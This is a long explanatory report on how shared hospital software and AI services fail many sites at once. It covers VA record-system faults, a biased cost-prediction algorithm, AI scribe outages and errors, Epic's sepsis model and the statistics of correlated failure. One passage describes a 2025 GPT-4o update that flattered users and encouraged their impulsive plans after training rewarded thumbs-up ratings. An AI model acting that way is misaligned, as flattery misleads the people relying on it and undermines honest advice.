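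Cerner removed the unmatched locations from the menu in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. Neither measure fully solved the problem. On June 23, 2022, the head of the VA's EHR program told investigators that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. That morning, the investigators had found 522 orders from six medical centers in the queue. In February 2023, the VA Office of Inspector General accepted that the VA had evaluated the queue and its safeguards. Its other recommendation was to review why Cerner had not told the VA, and it closed that one as not implemented.

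### Wrong drug codes at hospitals that never bought the software

By 2023 only five VA sites used the new EHR, while 166 medical centers still used the old one. Veterans can go to any of these facilities, so both systems send information to a shared database called the Health Data Repository. Every drug has its own identification number. When a doctor at a hospital with the old system prescribes something, the software looks up the numbers of the patient's other drugs in the repository and checks for allergies, duplicates and dangerous combinations.

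From October 2020, some of those numbers were wrong. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) traces the fault to Oracle's code for sending prescriptions to the repository. When the VA's mail-order pharmacy processed a patient's prescription together with at least one other, the code gave different drugs the same number.

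Patients received the correct drugs, and the new EHR recorded them correctly, but the copy in the repository was wrong. Doctors in Spokane therefore had no reason to suspect an error. The patients at risk were those who later visited a hospital that had never installed the new software. Suppose a veteran got warfarin from Spokane and the repository listed it under the number of a harmless antacid. If a doctor in another state then prescribed ibuprofen, the old system would not warn the doctor about the risk of bleeding.

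The same fault could also produce false warnings, which are easier to notice than missing ones. On March 31, 2023, a clinician at a hospital with the old system received an alert about a dangerous interaction between two drugs that do not interact. Staff realized the alert was wrong, and VA specialists found the cause the same day, after the error had gone undetected for more than two years.

Better testing could have caught the mistake. Oracle tested the connection using a plan from the VA's EHR office, but the plan focused on whether data reached the repository. Nobody checked whether the information was still accurate when a doctor at an old-system hospital looked it up.

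Oracle corrected its code on April 7, a week after the discovery. The correction applied only to new prescriptions, so data for about 120,000 patients remained wrong. About 67,000 of them had also received prescriptions at hospitals with the old system. The VA asked Oracle to send corrected data and then withdrew the request, reasoning that the affected prescriptions would all expire by April 2024. In the meantime, clinicians at 166 medical centers had to check drugs by hand for any patient who had been to one of the five sites using the new system. These checks are slow and error-prone for a patient on 20 drugs, and the inspector general found that VA leaders had no process to confirm that clinicians were doing them.

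Investigators also found other faults in the same connection. Some prescriptions and allergies were missing from the repository, some appeared twice, and some drugs that a doctor had stopped were still listed as active. The VA could not tell which patients these faults affected, so it treated all of the roughly 250,000 people with a prescription or recorded allergy from a new site as at risk.

The *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* (2024) to Congress describes a veteran who was endangered by a missing prescription. The veteran's body didn't produce enough of certain vital hormones, and the veteran needed the steroid prednisone. When the veteran entered a residential program at a site with the old EHR, the latest prednisone prescription was missing from the record there. A pharmacist and a nurse practitioner both reviewed the medicines as they were supposed to, but they worked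 from the same incomplete record and missed the omission. The patient, who also had a brain injury, could not remember all the medicines. On the fifth day the veteran began behaving strangely. Staff said there was no prednisone on the list, but the veteran then found the active prescription on a cell phone and went to an emergency room.

As of December 2023, the VA did not know whether the wrong codes had harmed any of the 67,000 patients. The VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation about notifying patients in November 2024 and the one about reviewing their care in May 2025. It has since closed all nine of its recommendations as implemented.

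### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

In the first three cases, the software did something its designers or users did not intend, but in the best-known case of a shared medical algorithm going wrong, the algorithm worked as its manufacturer intended. Many US health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. These programs are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one such algorithm that affected millions of people.

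The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims data, including age, diagnoses, drugs and costs, to predict the cost of their care the following year. It did not use race as an input. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically. Doctors received further information about their other patients above the 55th percentile and decided whether to enroll them.

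The researchers obtained the scores of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, together with their laboratory results, diagnoses and costs. At the cutoff for automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia than white patients with the same score.

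The error arose because the algorithm predicted costs rather than illness. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to obstacles such as poverty and poor transportation, and to problems in the relationship between Black patients and the health care system, including discrimination and mistrust. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how sick Black patients were.

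A hospital could have run the usual test for racial bias, comparing the algorithm's predictions with patients' actual costs, and found almost none. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, close to the equal costs a fair prediction should produce. But that test relies on cost being the right measure. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health.

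The researchers estimated the size of the racial bias in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The second estimate is a better guide to what a manufacturer could have achieved, because it comes from a working algorithm, whereas the simulation used patients' actual numbers of conditions.

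Cost was a poor choice of what to predict, because the manufacturer's stated goal was to identify people with complex health needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out that places in these programs are limited, so a patient who gets in because of a misleading score may take the place of someone sicker. Still, there were reasons to predict cost. One aim of the programs was to save money, and insurers record costs much more consistently than anyone records health. The algorithm that predicted cost was also somewhat better at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs, against 12.1% for the algorithm that predicted chronic conditions.

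Doctors corrected little of the bias, although they made many of the final decisions. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if the sickest among them had been chosen. This is worrying for hospitals that rely on doctors to catch an AI scribe's mistakes, though checking a note about a visit the doctor remembers is easier than judging a stranger's risk score.

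Buying from another company might not have helped. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. This was a weaker form of monoculture, in which different products shared an assumption. The data are more than ten years old and cover one hospital, so they are better evidence of how such an error arises than of how current products behave.

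Finding this kind of mistake doesn't necessarily take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for identifying a badly chosen target on the same problem. A sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, was enough to compare cost with alternative targets, though someone still has to think of those alternatives.

### Finding and repairing a shared mistake

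| Error | Shared layer | People exposed | Time undetected | Who found it | How it was corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK2 in SystmOne | Code translation table in a record system | 260,000 to 270,000 patients at about 2,600 practices | Up to seven years | TPP, the supplier | New table, recalculated scores and reviews by GPs |
| Unknown queue | Order routing in an EHR | Patients with more than 11,000 orders at Spokane; other customers' exposure unknown | Four days until the first report, but orders kept disappearing for months | A radiology technician, after patients asked about their scans | Fewer wrong choices on the menu, a warning for doctors and regular checks of the queue |
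| Wrong drug codes | Connection between an EHR and a shared database | About 120,000 patients | More than two years | Staff at a hospital with the old EHR | Corrected code within a week; old data left to expire |
| Care-management algorithm | Commercial risk score | Millions of patients | Unclear; the scores date from 2013 to 2015 and the study from 2019 | Outside researchers | Researchers showed that predicting illness reduced the bias |

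People found all three American errors by comparing the software's output with facts from outside the software, not through routine performance figures. Patients in Spokane knew that nobody had called them about a scan, a clinician knew that two drugs were safe together, and Obermeyer's team had blood tests.

An advantage of shared software is that one observant person can be enough to get a mistake fixed everywhere. After one hospital questioned a false alert, Oracle took only a week to correct the code for all five sites that were sending bad data, which protected patients at the other 166. TPP's new table likewise corrected the calculator at every SystmOne practice. If 2,600 practices had each built their own table, they would probably have made different mistakes, and someone would have had to find and fix each one separately. The manufacturer of the care-management algorithm could also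 change what the product predicted for every customer.

The unknown queue was harder to fix centrally because the list of valid locations differs between hospitals. Cerner expected each new VA site to need continuing help with it. News of the problem also hadn't reached Spokane's technician, who reported it as new when other customers had been discussing it for six years.

TPP could replace its table once for everyone, but GPs had to review the affected patients practice by practice. Some patients had moved to practices that did not use SystmOne, so a national health data agency had to trace them and send their old and new scores to their current doctors.

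## How many hospitals share the same AI, and has it failed them together?

AI scribes have spread quickly through US hospitals, and most hospitals that adopted one chose from the same three products. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) gives the best count. Researchers at Emory University used information from Epic about installations of the 12 scribes in its online marketplace. By June 2025, 1,744 of the 2,784 US hospitals that used Epic (62.6%) belonged to a health system that had installed, or was installing, at least one of these scribes. DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor made up more than 80% of the installations. Microsoft later combined its DAX Copilot scribe with its dictation software to make Dragon Copilot.

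The 62.6% includes every hospital in a health system that was trying a scribe, even in only a few clinics, so it doesn't measure how many doctors use one. It also leaves out hospitals that use other record systems, which are more than half of the country's 6,561. Even if none of those had a scribe, the 1,744 adopters would be 27% of all US hospitals. Hospitals outside metropolitan areas, which have the fewest nearby hospitals to rely on, were somewhat less likely to have a scribe (54.3%, against 64.7% in metropolitan areas, after adjusting for other differences).

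Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score for the US market in hospital record systems rose from 1,452 in 2012 to more than 2,500 in 2018. If three scribes share at least 80% of installations, the scribe market scores at least 2,100, however the three divide that share. But this measure treats each brand as separate, so the score would be the same even if all 12 scribes ran on one company's model.

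### Rival scribes on the same cloud

Epic supplied 42.3% of US acute-care hospitals in 2024, which held 54.9% of all US acute-care hospital beds, according to Abulibdeh and colleagues. By mid-2026 its share of the acute-care market was 43.7%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The AI boom could boost Epic's position, health system execs say*.

In February 2026 Epic released a scribe, AI Charting, which drafts the note and prepares orders from the conversation. It competes with Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, but a spokesperson said in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption* that Epic works with Microsoft on the product and uses various models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft (2023) had already announced that the two companies would combine its Azure OpenAI service with Epic's software. A hospital that replaced Dragon Copilot with AI Charting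 would therefore still depend on Azure.

Many hospitals may prefer to get AI from the company that supplies their electronic records. Redesign Health, a venture capital firm, surveyed 112 leaders of health systems that use Epic, and 71% called their organizations "Epic-first". About half were interested in Epic's AI scribe. The sample is small and the firm backs startups that want to sell to these buyers, but the preference makes sense. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that hospitals are more than five times as likely to exchange patient data when they have the same record supplier, and that leaving Epic would cost a large health system hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

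Hospitals often can't tell which model they depend on, because their contract is with the scribe company, which may rent its model from a cloud service. The company can use different models for different steps, or switch models, without the doctor noticing. If a hospital asked which model it was using, even an accurate answer might be out of date a few months later.

An outage sometimes reveals which AI service a product depends on. On March 10, 2026, customers of RFPIO, a business product, received a warning that problems with Azure OpenAI could disrupt its AI features (Pingoru, *RFPIO incident*, 2026). The product's dependence on Microsoft or OpenAI isn't apparent from its name. Still, two products on one cloud don't necessarily fail together. The Azure fault that day affected only one model, GPT-5.2, so a product that used a different model could have kept working.

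### The Dragon Copilot failure of February 2026

The clearest case of a shared AI service failing many hospitals at once began on or before February 12, 2026. Doctors could record visits with DAX Copilot and Dragon Copilot, but the software did not properly turn the recordings into notes. Microsoft blamed a change to Azure OpenAI that had caused a global outage in some of its functions, according to customer notices reproduced in Pingoru's *Nuance incident* (2026). The fault affected Microsoft's mobile app, the version that works with its dictation software, and the version inside Epic.

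At 8:30 a.m. Eastern time on February 12, Microsoft told customers that Azure OpenAI had already reversed the change by restoring the earlier version, and that note processing was back to normal. Microsoft was still investigating at 4:07 p.m., and at 5:12 p.m. it again announced that new visits were being processed normally. A hospital that relied on the morning notice could easily have concluded too soon that the problem was over.

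To produce notes from visits during the outage, Microsoft's engineers had to process the recordings again, and by 9:30 the next morning they had finished about 90%. For urgent notes, Microsoft suggested adding a short recording containing some sound, which might prompt the system to deliver the draft. Microsoft closed the incident on February 17. Status trackers give its length as five days, but that is how long the notice stayed open, not how long doctors went without notes. IsDown's *Outage in Dragon (US)* (2026), which reproduces the same notices, lists the incident as minor.

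Microsoft did not publish the number of hospitals or visits affected, or when the fault began. Its public list of Azure incidents for February does not include an engineering review of this one. The records show a common cause and a shared loss of service, but no one has reported an injury to a patient.

Recovery was easier than after the CrowdStrike crash because the faulty change was on Microsoft's servers, and the company could reverse it without sending anyone to a hospital. But by delaying notes, an outage can also make silent errors in the same product harder to catch. Doctors can notice an omitted instruction only if they remember the visit, which is harder after another day and 20 more patients.

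### When the safeguards fail as well

A month later, Azure OpenAI had a failure that Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes in much more detail. On March 9, engineers updated GPT-5.2 with settings that the software running the model did not yet support. Requests that reached the mismatched software failed. The mistake resembles the mismatch behind the CrowdStrike crash.

Microsoft had released the update in stages, a precaution that CrowdStrike adopted after its crash. But the early stages had too few copies of the model to reveal the fault, and the update reached every region before engineers knew that customers had a problem. Their monitoring was also slow to react because it classified this type of error as the customer's mistake. Then a separate fault in the system that directs traffic sent too many requests to a few regions while others had spare capacity. The disruption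 lasted about 20 hours and affected seven regions, including parts of the US, Britain and Australia. Microsoft's review doesn't mention hospital products, so it shows how the shared infrastructure failed but not whether the failure affected care.

Another failure, on September 29, 2026, began with a routine update in Sweden. The update cleared stored account information at a busy time of day, so the service had to look it all up again. Microsoft reports that traffic to one internal service rose to about 20 times its normal level. Automatic health checks then flagged overloaded servers as broken and kept restarting them, which left fewer to handle the traffic. Customers had trouble for almost six hours, until engineers changed the health check.

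Separate systems can also fail close together because they share a schedule that no one has noticed. Azure Government, which serves US public agencies, and Azure in China are separate clouds, each with its own security key. Both keys dated from the same day in February 2025, and a setting that should have been off automatically replaced them both on December 8. Microsoft says its engineers were still repairing the Chinese cloud when the American one failed. They had discussed whether the problem could spread to other clouds but did not yet understand it well enough to stop it. Azure Government customers had trouble managing services including Azure OpenAI.

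On August 28, 2026, a power loss at a US data center disrupted Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's scribe. Microsoft switched it to backup equipment, but the problem continued. According to the notices in Pingoru's *Nuance Outage History* (2026), doctors with the standalone app could record visits but couldn't open their drafts, while hospitals with the scribe built into Epic still received theirs. The failure began before 3 a.m. Eastern time, which probably limited the damage. In July, a fault on Epic's side had prevented some doctors from starting the scribe at all.

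### How reliable are the AI services?

The companies that run the largest AI models publish their own availability figures. The table combines figures from Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data-center operators, and Notebookcheck, a technology site. An API is the connection other companies' software uses to reach a model.

| Service | 90 days ending | Availability | Equivalent time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
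| Claude API | Late April 2026 | 99.05% | About 20 hours |
| Claude website | September 2026 | 99.4% | About 13 hours |
| ChatGPT | September 2026 | 99.64% | About 8 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | September 2026 | 99.94% | About 1 hour |

The API figures are the relevant ones for a hospital, since a scribe doesn't go through the ChatGPT website. They are only a rough guide, because a company that rents the same model from Microsoft or Amazon depends on that supplier's equipment and may have a better or worse record.

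User complaints suggest that disruptions have become more frequent. Ookla, which owns the complaint-tracking site Downdetector, counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of reports. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports six such days across four major AI apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

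Claude was not necessarily broken 20 times as often as ChatGPT, because it began 2025 with almost no reports, and a service with a low baseline can reach ten times its usual number more easily. More people also depended on these services by 2026, so more would have complained about the same fault. The totals can't show correlated failure, because they count a day on which two services failed together the same as two separate days.

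On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed at about the same time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted about half an hour, while Anthropic blamed its infrastructure. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its computing center in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologized to the partners that rent computers there. No public information confirms that the three outages had a common cause.

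ChatGPT and Claude can go down together by coincidence. If ChatGPT is down 0.36% of the time and Claude 0.6%, and their outages are independent, both will be down together for about three minutes in an average 90-day period, which is equivalent to one half-hour overlap every two or three years. Both may be more likely to fail on a weekday morning in the US, when demand is high and engineers are at work, which would make overlaps more common without any shared fault. Still, a hospital that keeps one of these services as a backup for the other should find out whether they rent the same computers.

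### When the answers get worse

A model can also become worse while its service stays up. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with them too readily, and could encourage their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had changed the training in several ways, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery.

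The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update anyway. A small trial can catch a fault that makes users unhappy, but these users liked the flattery. The care-management algorithm had a similar problem, because its predictions looked accurate as long as the test measured cost.

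The GPT-4o update affected ChatGPT, and there is no evidence that it changed a hospital's notes. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can usually stay on a dated version, which protects them from sudden changes but not from faults already in that version.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three less visible faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. The second sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, and it could drop the most likely next word from the ranked list the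 model chooses from.

The faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different types of hardware, so users' complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules, though justified, also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Customers' exposure to the routing fault depended on where they got the model. It affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud and fewer than one in 200,000 through Google's. Two hospital products using the same version of Claude could therefore have very different error rates. Anthropic did not report any effect on medical care. But an AI scribe that left out the right word in a few notes at each hospital would be much harder to notice than one that stopped working, and no hospital could have found the cause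 from its own records.

### Epic's sepsis model

The best-studied AI in shared hospital software, the Epic Sepsis Model, is older than these language models. It used information in a patient's record, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to calculate a risk score for sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals had the model.

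Few outsiders had checked whether Epic's sepsis model worked. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, about 7%. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged one in three patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%).

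The model also flagged many patients without sepsis. Alerts would have gone off in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model would have been most useful for finding patients whom doctors were overlooking, but it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases. It scored 0.63 overall for telling patients with sepsis from those without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83.

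These results come from one medical center and an early version of the model, and researchers disagree about exactly when sepsis begins. The study measured how well the model predicted sepsis, not whether its errors harmed patients. Doctors recognized many of the cases the model missed. The model could still have harmed someone if a doctor took the lack of an alert as reassurance, or ignored a correct alert after too many false ones, but the study didn't test for either.

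The pandemic provided evidence of a shared change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients because they had canceled planned operations, yet alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

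Some of those patients were very ill, so not all of the extra alerts were mistakes. The researchers counted alerts but did not check how many were correct. Still, the same model issued many more alerts at many hospitals in the same weeks, with no change to its code. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan's hospital turned the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. The common cause was a new disease that was absent from the model's training data.

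Epic released a revised version in 2022. Ross (2022), in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, reported that it used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. The second change matters because an alert is of little use once treatment has begun. Epic also recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it. Local training should make hospitals' errors less alike, but each hospital then has to check its own version, because a good result at one is weaker evidence that the model works at another. The 2021 figures come from the old model, so they should not be used to judge the current one.

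### Invented words in transcripts and notes

Newer speech-recognition systems can write sentences that nobody spoke, as well as mishear words as older ones did. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI lets anyone download, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or made false claims about a person. Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia, who tend to pause for longer.

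The recordings were not medical visits, but hospitals were already using Whisper. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things no one ever said* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a scribe that the company Nabla had built on it. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language and said it was working on the problem, so the 1% figure may not apply to its product. Nabla also deleted the original audio to protect patients' privacy, so if a doctor missed an invented sentence, nobody could later check it against the recording.

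Language models can introduce errors into clinical notes even when the transcript is perfect. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), some of them from the scribe company Tortus, had clinicians check 450 notes that language models had written from consultation transcripts. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* reports that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were invented, or about two for every five notes. The clinicians judged 44% of these serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. They also found that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts were wrongly left out of the notes. The team was testing different instructions to the model, some much better than others, so these are not error rates for a finished product.

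Reports from working hospitals are less precise. Kaiser Permanente provides AI scribes to more than 25,000 clinicians. Daniel Yang, who leads its AI work, says in KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* that invented text is "quite rare". A note might include a referral to a neurologist that the doctor never mentioned. OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals*, a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, describes Kaiser clinicians in Oakland who said that Abridge's notes were often inaccurate. Both accounts could be right, because a note can be inaccurate without containing invented text. Neither gives an error rate or documents an injury.

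Doctors are supposed to catch these mistakes when they review the drafts, but Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, doubts that people can stay alert for long. He worries more as scribes improve, because a doctor who has read 200 good drafts has less reason to read the next one closely.

The most direct evidence on harm comes from *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025), a randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. The trial assigned 238 doctors to use DAX Copilot, use Nabla, or write notes as usual. Doctors who used the scribes reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. That is reassuring about common harms, but doctors in a trial know that researchers are interested in mistakes, and 238 doctors are too few to detect a rare injury. The trial also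 couldn't show whether the same scribe was making the same errors at other hospitals.

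## How does a shared supplier change the odds and size of a failure?

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of losing their AI scribe on any given day. On average, ten lose it each day, whether they all buy from one supplier or from a thousand different ones. A shared supplier changes how far the number on a single day can stray from that average.

### The same average, a much worse worst day

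The correlation ρ (rho) measures how strongly two hospitals tend to fail together. It is 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same days. If each hospital fails on a given day with probability p, the chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1−p). When p is 1% and ρ is 0.1, that chance is 0.109%, about eleven times the 0.01% for independent hospitals. On a day when one hospital loses its scribe, the other has about an 11% chance of losing its own, instead of the usual 1%.

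For n hospitals with the same p, and the same ρ between every pair, the number of failures has

expected value = np

variance = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ]

The variance is the average squared distance from the expected value, and the standard deviation is its square root. Each hospital contributes p(1−p), which gives the np(1−p) in front of the brackets. Each hospital can also fail together with any of the n−1 others, and each of those adds ρp(1−p). A large group has so many pairs that even a small correlation adds substantially to the variance.

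For the 1,000 hospitals, an average of ten lose their scribe each day whatever the value of ρ. The standard deviation is about 3 if failures are independent, 10 if ρ is only 0.01, 32 if ρ is 0.1, and about 99 if ρ is 1. When ρ is 1, all 1,000 hospitals lose their scribe on one day out of 100, and none do on the other 99.

The CrowdStrike crash shows that failures at different hospitals can be far from independent. Hospitals' record connections usually had about six failures a day. If those failures had been independent, the standard deviation of the daily count would have been about 2.4. The 128 failures on July 19, the day of the crash, were roughly 50 standard deviations above normal.

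Even p and ρ together don't determine how bad the worst day can be. Suppose one day in eleven is risky, perhaps because demand is high. On those days each hospital separately has an 11% chance of losing its scribe, and on other days no hospital loses it. In a second case, each hospital has a 1% chance of losing its scribe every day. Failures are independent on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth all the hospitals depend on one system and fail together if it fails. Both cases have an average of ten failures a day, a correlation of about 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 32. In the first case, a risky day affects about 110 hospitals, and practically never as many as 200. In the second, all 1,000 go down about once in 1,000 days. Telling which case applies requires knowing what the hospitals share.

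### When simultaneous failures do more harm

Twenty hospitals in one region can take each other's patients as long as no more than three are down. If each hospital fails independently on 1% of days, four or more will be down on the same day about once in 64 years. If all twenty depend on one system that fails on 1% of days, they will all be down once in 100 days, with no nearby hospital able to take their patients.

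The table shows the cases between these extremes. Its last column assumes the correlation comes from a single system that takes down all twenty hospitals when it fails.

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of daily failures among 1,000 hospitals | How often at least four of 20 hospitals are down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Once in 23,000 days |
| 0.01 | 10 | Once in 7,000 days |
| 0.1 | 32 | Once in 960 days |
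| 1 | 99 | Once in 100 days |

In every row, the twenty hospitals lose a combined 73 days of service a year. If each lost day did the same harm whatever was happening at the other hospitals, the expected harm would also be the same in every row. Many silent errors are like this. A patient who missed out on statins because of QRISK2's faulty table was not made worse off by someone in another city also having a wrong score. For such errors, the error rate and the time it takes to find the fault matter more than the correlation.

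Correlation can reduce harm when a single failure causes most of the damage. An emergency patient may need the laboratory, scanning and pharmacy software all to be working. If these run on three separate systems, each down on 1% of days, at least one will be down on about 3% of days, compared with 1% if they all run on one system that is equally reliable.

If losing many hospitals at once does k times as much harm as losing the same number on separate days, a shared system must fail about 1/k as often as separate systems to be equally safe. If a simultaneous failure is twice as harmful, the twenty hospitals should accept a shared system that fails on fewer than 0.5% of days. If it is ten times as harmful, the limit is 0.1%. A large supplier with spare equipment and engineers on duty all night may well be twice as reliable as a small hospital's server room, but being ten times as reliable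 would be much harder.

Nobody has measured k for hospitals. A small study found that cardiac arrest survival fell at hospitals near another hospital that was under cyberattack, which suggests that k could be well above 1.

### Two checks with the same weakness

A hospital can also misjudge how much protection it gets from checking something twice. The standard way to estimate this is the beta-factor model, which comes from nuclear safety. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of engineering lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, credits K. N. Fleming with introducing the model in 1975 and calls it perhaps the most widely used approach in any industry.

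The model divides a component's failures into two kinds. A fraction β (beta) comes from common causes, which disable every similar component at once. The rest strike each component separately. If each of two checks fails with probability p, then

probability that both fail ≈ βp + [(1−β)p]²

With p at 1% and β at 10%, the chance that both checks fail is 0.1% plus 0.008%, or about 0.11%. If the checks were independent, it would be 0.01%. The second check therefore makes a total failure about nine times less likely, instead of a hundred. A third check of the same kind would hardly help, because the 0.1% from common causes would remain.

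The veteran whose prednisone was missing from the record had two such checks. Both reviewers relied on that record, so both were likely to miss the prednisone, however careful they were.

Engineers estimate β from failure records, expert judgment or checklists. According to slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, the 37-question checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the computers that decide when to act, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for parts such as valves. An older checklist by Humphreys gives values from about 0.1% for the best answers to 30% for the worst, and puts the most weight on operating procedures and on how well the components are separated. The slides also report complaints that the scores in IEC 61508 seem arbitrary. Nobody designed these checklists for language models, and two models trained on much the same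 text could have a far higher β than two pressure sensors. When failures are rare, β is nearly equal to ρ, so researchers can estimate β by measuring how often different models make the same mistakes.

The model assumes that a common cause always disables everything, so it can overstate the size of a failure. The Azure OpenAI fault of March 2026, for example, affected one AI model in seven regions and left others working.

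Rausand and Lundteigen also distinguish a root cause, the basic fault that someone would have to correct, from a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that fault. In the CrowdStrike crash, the root cause was the mismatch between the file and the program. There were two coupling factors: many computers ran the same program, and they received the file at the same time. Releasing updates in stages weakens the coupling but does not remove root causes, as better testing does.

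For faults that stay hidden until someone tests for them, the time between tests matters as well. If each of two redundant components develops hidden faults at rate λ, and engineers test both at intervals of τ, the slides give the average fraction of time that neither works as roughly

[(1−β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

Suppose each of the two components develops a hidden fault once in ten years and β is 10%. With yearly tests, both are out of action at once about 0.77% of the time, and common causes account for 0.5 percentage points of that. Monthly tests reduce the total to about 0.04%, nearly all of it from common causes. The formula assumes that a test always finds the fault, but the obvious test of QRISK2 would have missed its fault.

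### How a more accurate algorithm can lower the total

A shared system can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing breaks. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed this with a simple hiring model. Two employers hire from the same pool of candidates, and each can rank them using its own managers or a slightly more accurate algorithm. The two sets of managers make separate mistakes, but the algorithm gives both employers the same ranking. The employers then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

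Three candidates are enough to produce the effect. Suppose they are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either employer, and that the managers put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60% of the time. The figures below use the Mallows model, one of the two kinds of ranking model that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyzed. In this model, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

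| Method of ranking | Average value of the person each employer hires | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their managers | 1.241 each | 2.483 |
| One uses the algorithm, the other its managers | 1.279 with the algorithm, 1.228 with the managers | 2.507 |
| Both use the algorithm | 1.237 each | 2.474 |

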